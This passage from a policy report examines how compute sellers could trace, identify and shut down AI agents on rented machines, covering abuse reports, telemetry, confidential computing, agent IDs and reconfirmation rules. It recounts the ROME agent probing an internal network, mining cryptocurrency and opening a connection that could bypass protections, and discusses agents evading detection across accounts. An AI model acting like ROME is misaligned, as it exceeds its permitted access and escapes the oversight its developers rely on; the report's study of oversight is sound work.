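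An identity rule limited to large servers would cover machines that can run a model like Kimi K3 in a single box and miss those that can run only smaller models. Many people can run Qwen3.8-27B at home, so identity checks on single-card rentals would add little. The size limit would need regular revision because small models are improving quickly, and agents on exempt machines could soon be as capable as those the rule covers today. The rule would not reach hosts abroad unless their governments adopted something similar.

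## What a known customer allows after the machine is rented

Some agents will get a machine no matter what sellers ask at sign-up. If one does harm, someone has to find the machine, find whoever is responsible and stop the agent. A verified customer name helps with only part of this.

### From an abuse report to a person

Suppose a hospital notices that a rented server has been trying to break into its patient records. It has the server's internet address and the time of the attack. Public registries show which company holds the address, so the hospital sends a report to that company, which rented out the server. The company looks up which machine had the address at that time and which account was paying for it. It needs the customer's name and contact details only for the next step, when it takes them from the account and asks the customer to stop the agent. If no one answers, it shuts the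 machine off.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an IP address can change hands and that several users can share one, so tracing an agent's actions also requires the time the address was used. On a marketplace, the address may lead to the host first, and on Akash the trace may end at a wallet.

| Step | Needs a verified identity? | Lent account | Hidden operator | Ownerless agent |
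|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address to machine | No | Works | Works | Works |
| Machine to account | No | Works | Works | Works |
| Account to person | Yes | Finds the responsible person | May find a false name or the victim of a stolen one | Finds a former owner, or nobody |
| Asking the person to stop the agent | No, but it needs contact details that work | Usually works | The operator ignores the request or moves the agent | Nobody answers |
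| Shutting off the machine | No | Works | Works | Works |
| Keeping the customer from coming back | Yes | Rarely necessary | Works if the seller recognises the person | Works if every new account needs a person |

The seller can always shut off its own machine, but it may be wrong to do so. The server that attacked the hospital might be rented by an online shop that had been hacked. If the seller can reach the shop's owner, it can ask before it takes the shop offline. If it has only an email address that nobody reads, it has to choose between letting the attack continue and cutting off a customer who may be innocent.

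Shutting off one machine also leaves an agent's other machines running. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, imagine a faulty agent that disrupts many websites at once. Each website can block the agent's address, but the agent can move on to websites that haven't. Similarly, if an agent rented machines from three sellers, a report to one would leave it running on the other two sellers' machines. A verified name would let the sellers link the three accounts if they shared information and the agent's operator used the same name each time.

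### Four roles for sellers of computing power

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that sellers of computing power should help governments regulate AI, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. They propose four roles:

- **Security:** protecting customers' models and data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** storing information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.
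- **Verification:** checking who customers are and whether they use the machines as they say they do.
- **Enforcement:** limiting or ending access for customers who break the rules.

They rate keeping records and closing accounts as highly feasible, since sellers already do both. They think checking identities is likely to be feasible too, if sellers concentrate on large-scale customers. For those customers, they suggest methods that banks use for risky clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

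An agent on a few GPUs would fall far outside this scheme, which is aimed at the most capable AI models and deliberately leaves out individuals and small firms. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Hyperstack used 32 for Kimi K3, about one two-thousandth as many.

Their examples of enforcement nevertheless include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. A seller could do this by closing the account the system runs on. But Heim and colleagues conclude that a seller can't yet block a particular model across all its machines, because finding the copies would require looking at customers' code or data. If an agent had copied itself to a second account under another name, the seller would need some other clue to connect the two accounts.

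### What a seller can see without reading the work

Without opening any files, sellers have a record of the customer's name, card details and login addresses, the type of machine rented and the hours of use. They also measure power use and network traffic to keep their data centres running, and some record how hard each chip is working. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can falsify much of the personal information but can hardly alter the billing data, because the seller measures it.

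Such measurements can reveal what kind of work a machine is doing. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high, and the problem would be worse for rare cases. Suppose 100 of a seller's 100,000 rentals are running harmful agents, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless rentals. The detector would catch 95 of the harmful rentals but also flag 4,995 harmless ones. The seller could not reasonably shut them all off, but it could contact the customers, which is easier if it knows who they are.

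No detector of this kind seems to exist for agents. Research has concentrated on recognising training, which governments might want to limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review from April, noted that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) ran such a test in June on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. A seller might use this work to spot a hidden operator who is retraining an open-weight model. But an agent that only runs a finished model is doing inference, as a chatbot does, and the measurements don't show whether a person is supervising it.

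### How a firewall exposed ROME

A provider can notice an agent without checking anyone's identity, as happened with ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency on its training GPUs. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' report from December, says the first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which monitors network traffic. The developers held an urgent meeting early one morning because the firewall had flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

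The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the times with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that it had started the actions itself. In one case it had connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the network's protections. Nobody had asked the model to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The developers consider the behavior a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

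Alibaba Cloud presumably knew whose servers these were, which helped the alert reach people who could act on it but didn't help the company detect the problem. Those people could not identify the agent from the alerts alone, and without their training records they might have kept looking for an intruder. They later restricted ROME more tightly, according to Live Science, and added examples of safe behaviour to its training.

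The same alert would be less useful in the other two cases. If the operator were hidden, the alert would go to the person who started the agent, so the seller would have to act without the customer's help. Nobody would read the alert if the agent had no owner. ROME was also easier to notice than a harmless agent would be, because it probed a network and mined cryptocurrency.

### What confidential computing hides

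The owner of a rented machine can normally read anything in its memory, including a customer's files and an AI model's output. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the customer's part of the memory with keys that the owner's software never holds. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software loaded at startup. In a step called attestation, the customer can check this record before sending any data.

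On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200 and B300, the protection covers prompts, answers and the model's parameters, both in the GPU's memory and on the connections between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the older H100 encrypts data on the way to the GPU but not the GPU's own memory or the links between GPUs. When that paper appeared, only Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential computing mode for regular use.

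Marketplace renters have more reason to want this protection, since they often don't know who owns the machine. Akash introduced it in July 2026. Before then, Osuri writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, customers could not entrust data such as medical records and valuable model parameters to an unknown host. A renter requests the protection by adding one line to the order, and only hosts with suitable hardware can bid. Akash's *Confidential Compute* describes the feature as experimental. Osuri warns that some orders may get no bids because few hosts support it so far, and that renters can't be sure the protection is working unless they also carry out attestation.

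Most of the steps that follow an abuse report still work with confidential computing. The seller still knows which account or wallet is paying, which machine it uses and for how long. The host still carries the machine's network traffic and can turn the machine off. But a host that suspects something can no longer look inside the machine to check. Akash's version also turns off the GPU's performance counters, because they can leak information about the work. Heim and colleagues wanted sellers to use these counters, among other measurements, to estimate how much computing a customer does while protecting the customer's privacy. The host therefore has to rely more on network alarms and on knowing its customer.

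Heim and colleagues also see a use for the technology in regulation. A customer could use attestation to prove a fact about its work to the seller, such as that a model had passed a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. In principle, an agent's owner could prove in the same way that the agent's control program includes a spending limit. In 2024 these methods had not been fully tested in practice, and a hidden operator would have no reason to volunteer such proof.

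### Identifying the agent as well as the customer

A customer record identifies an account, and one account may run hundreds of agents. Knowing which model each agent uses doesn't help much to tell them apart. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents without a central authority, treats the fingerprint of a model's parameters as only a partial identifier, because all agents built on the same release share it. For example, every agent that runs an unmodified copy of Kimi K3 would have the same fingerprint.

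Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent its own ID, like an aircraft's tail number, with information attached such as past incidents and the agents that created it or that it created. In one example, an agent starts several others to make scam phone calls. The phone company records their IDs, and investigators use them to trace the calls back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably do this with internet addresses, only more slowly. They recommend limited trials and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with lower limits.

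This proposal has a gap for open-weight agents. The company that runs an AI system for its users would issue the IDs, but when someone runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, there is no such company to issue one. Chan and colleagues leave the details for later and suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates automatically. A fully automatic service would also give an ID to an ownerless agent, unless it first required the name of a responsible person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this link between an agent and a legal person "identity binding" and compares it to car registration. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a lawsuit.

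*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed what it is about to do. The person would sign a digital credential that states the agent's permissions. Someone who wants an agent to book a flight could then authorise it to buy from certain websites up to a fixed price, instead of handing over a card number. A similar credential for renting computers might limit the agent to one GPU for a week, which would have prevented the $6,531 AWS bill if AWS had enforced it.

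Existing login systems don't handle AI agents well. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, they assume that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once, from the person to a single program. Without changes, an agent either logs in as its user or holds a key that allows too much, as cloud access keys can. There is also no standard way to record permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, would prevent an agent from passing on permissions it doesn't have. It also recommends that permissions expire and requires a way to cancel them.

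*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. A government or another trusted institution would issue at most one to each person, after a step that software can't complete alone, such as appearing in person. The holder would get a different pseudonym at each service. A seller could then limit each person to a few GPUs, or keep out someone it had expelled, without learning a name, even on a market like Akash, where one person can create any number of wallets. But an investigator could not identify the customer, even if the seller and the credential's issuer both helped.

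| Proposal | What it proves | Does it lead to a named person? | What happens when the owner disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which agent did something | Only if the ID includes one | The ID stays valid until someone cancels it |
| Authenticated delegation | That an agent acts for a certain person, within certain limits | Yes, if the person's own login is tied to a verified identity | The permission ends on its expiry date, if it has one |
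| Personhood credential | That a real person opened the account | No | The account stays open unless the seller asks again |

All three proposals depend on whoever issues the proof. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. Sellers of shell companies were similarly careless about checking their customers' identities.

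### A named person who has to reconfirm

An ordinary identity check stops being useful if the verified customer later loses interest or dies. A stricter check would require every account on which software can order machines to have a named person who periodically confirms that they are still responsible for it.

The proposals contain parts of this idea. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that at least one human should answer for each agent, and OIDC-A recommends permissions that expire. The 2024 proposed rule mentions periodic checks of foreign customers' details without saying how often. None of them combines these parts into a rule for sellers of computing power, so the details below and their likely effects are inferences.

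Suppose the person has to confirm every 30 days and gets seven more days if they forget, after which the seller shuts off the machines. If owners disappear at random moments, an abandoned agent keeps running on average for

30 ÷ 2 + 7 = 22 days,

and for at most 37. Without the rule, the abandoned agent with $10,000 could run the small Qwen3.8-27B for almost seven months. With Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, it would run out of money within a week anyway.

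The confirmation has to be something that only a person can give. An email with a link wouldn't be enough, since an agent may manage its owner's mailbox. A face check like the one NIST accepts would be harder for an agent to pass, and a personhood credential might work without revealing a name each time, if the person had to be present to use it. Neither can prevent an agent from persuading or paying someone to confirm for it, but that person would then have taken on responsibility for the agent.

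For a lent account, the main benefit is that the seller can regularly remind the account holder what is running. A list of running machines and their cost might help them notice an agent they had forgotten, though many people would probably confirm the list without reading it, as they do with terms of service. Only a spending limit can stop an agent that spends thousands of dollars in a day, because a monthly reminder would come too late.

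A hidden operator could answer every confirmation request from the seller. Repeated checks would make a stolen identity harder to use, because the operator would have to keep passing as the victim. If each check had an independent 10% chance of exposing the operator, monthly checks would have a 72% chance of doing so within a year. The real chance is probably lower, because a forgery that has passed a check once will often pass it again. If the operator uses their own name or an accomplice's, the rule adds little beyond an up-to-date contact.

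The biggest difficulty is deciding which accounts the rule covers. Orders signed with an access key don't show whether an AI agent placed them, so the seller would have to rely on customers to declare their agents or include every account that uses keys. Most honest customers might declare theirs, but a hidden operator would not. Including every account would affect many companies that have nothing to do with AI. If a seller had 100,000 such accounts and 1% of them missed a confirmation each month, it would have to shut off 1,000 accounts a month, some belonging to shops or hospitals.

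The seller could reduce the harm by asking for a second contact and by blocking new orders before turning off any machines. It could also apply the rule only to accounts that rent GPUs, but this would miss many of the abandoned agents that the rule suits best, because they run on cheap servers and buy their model's output elsewhere.
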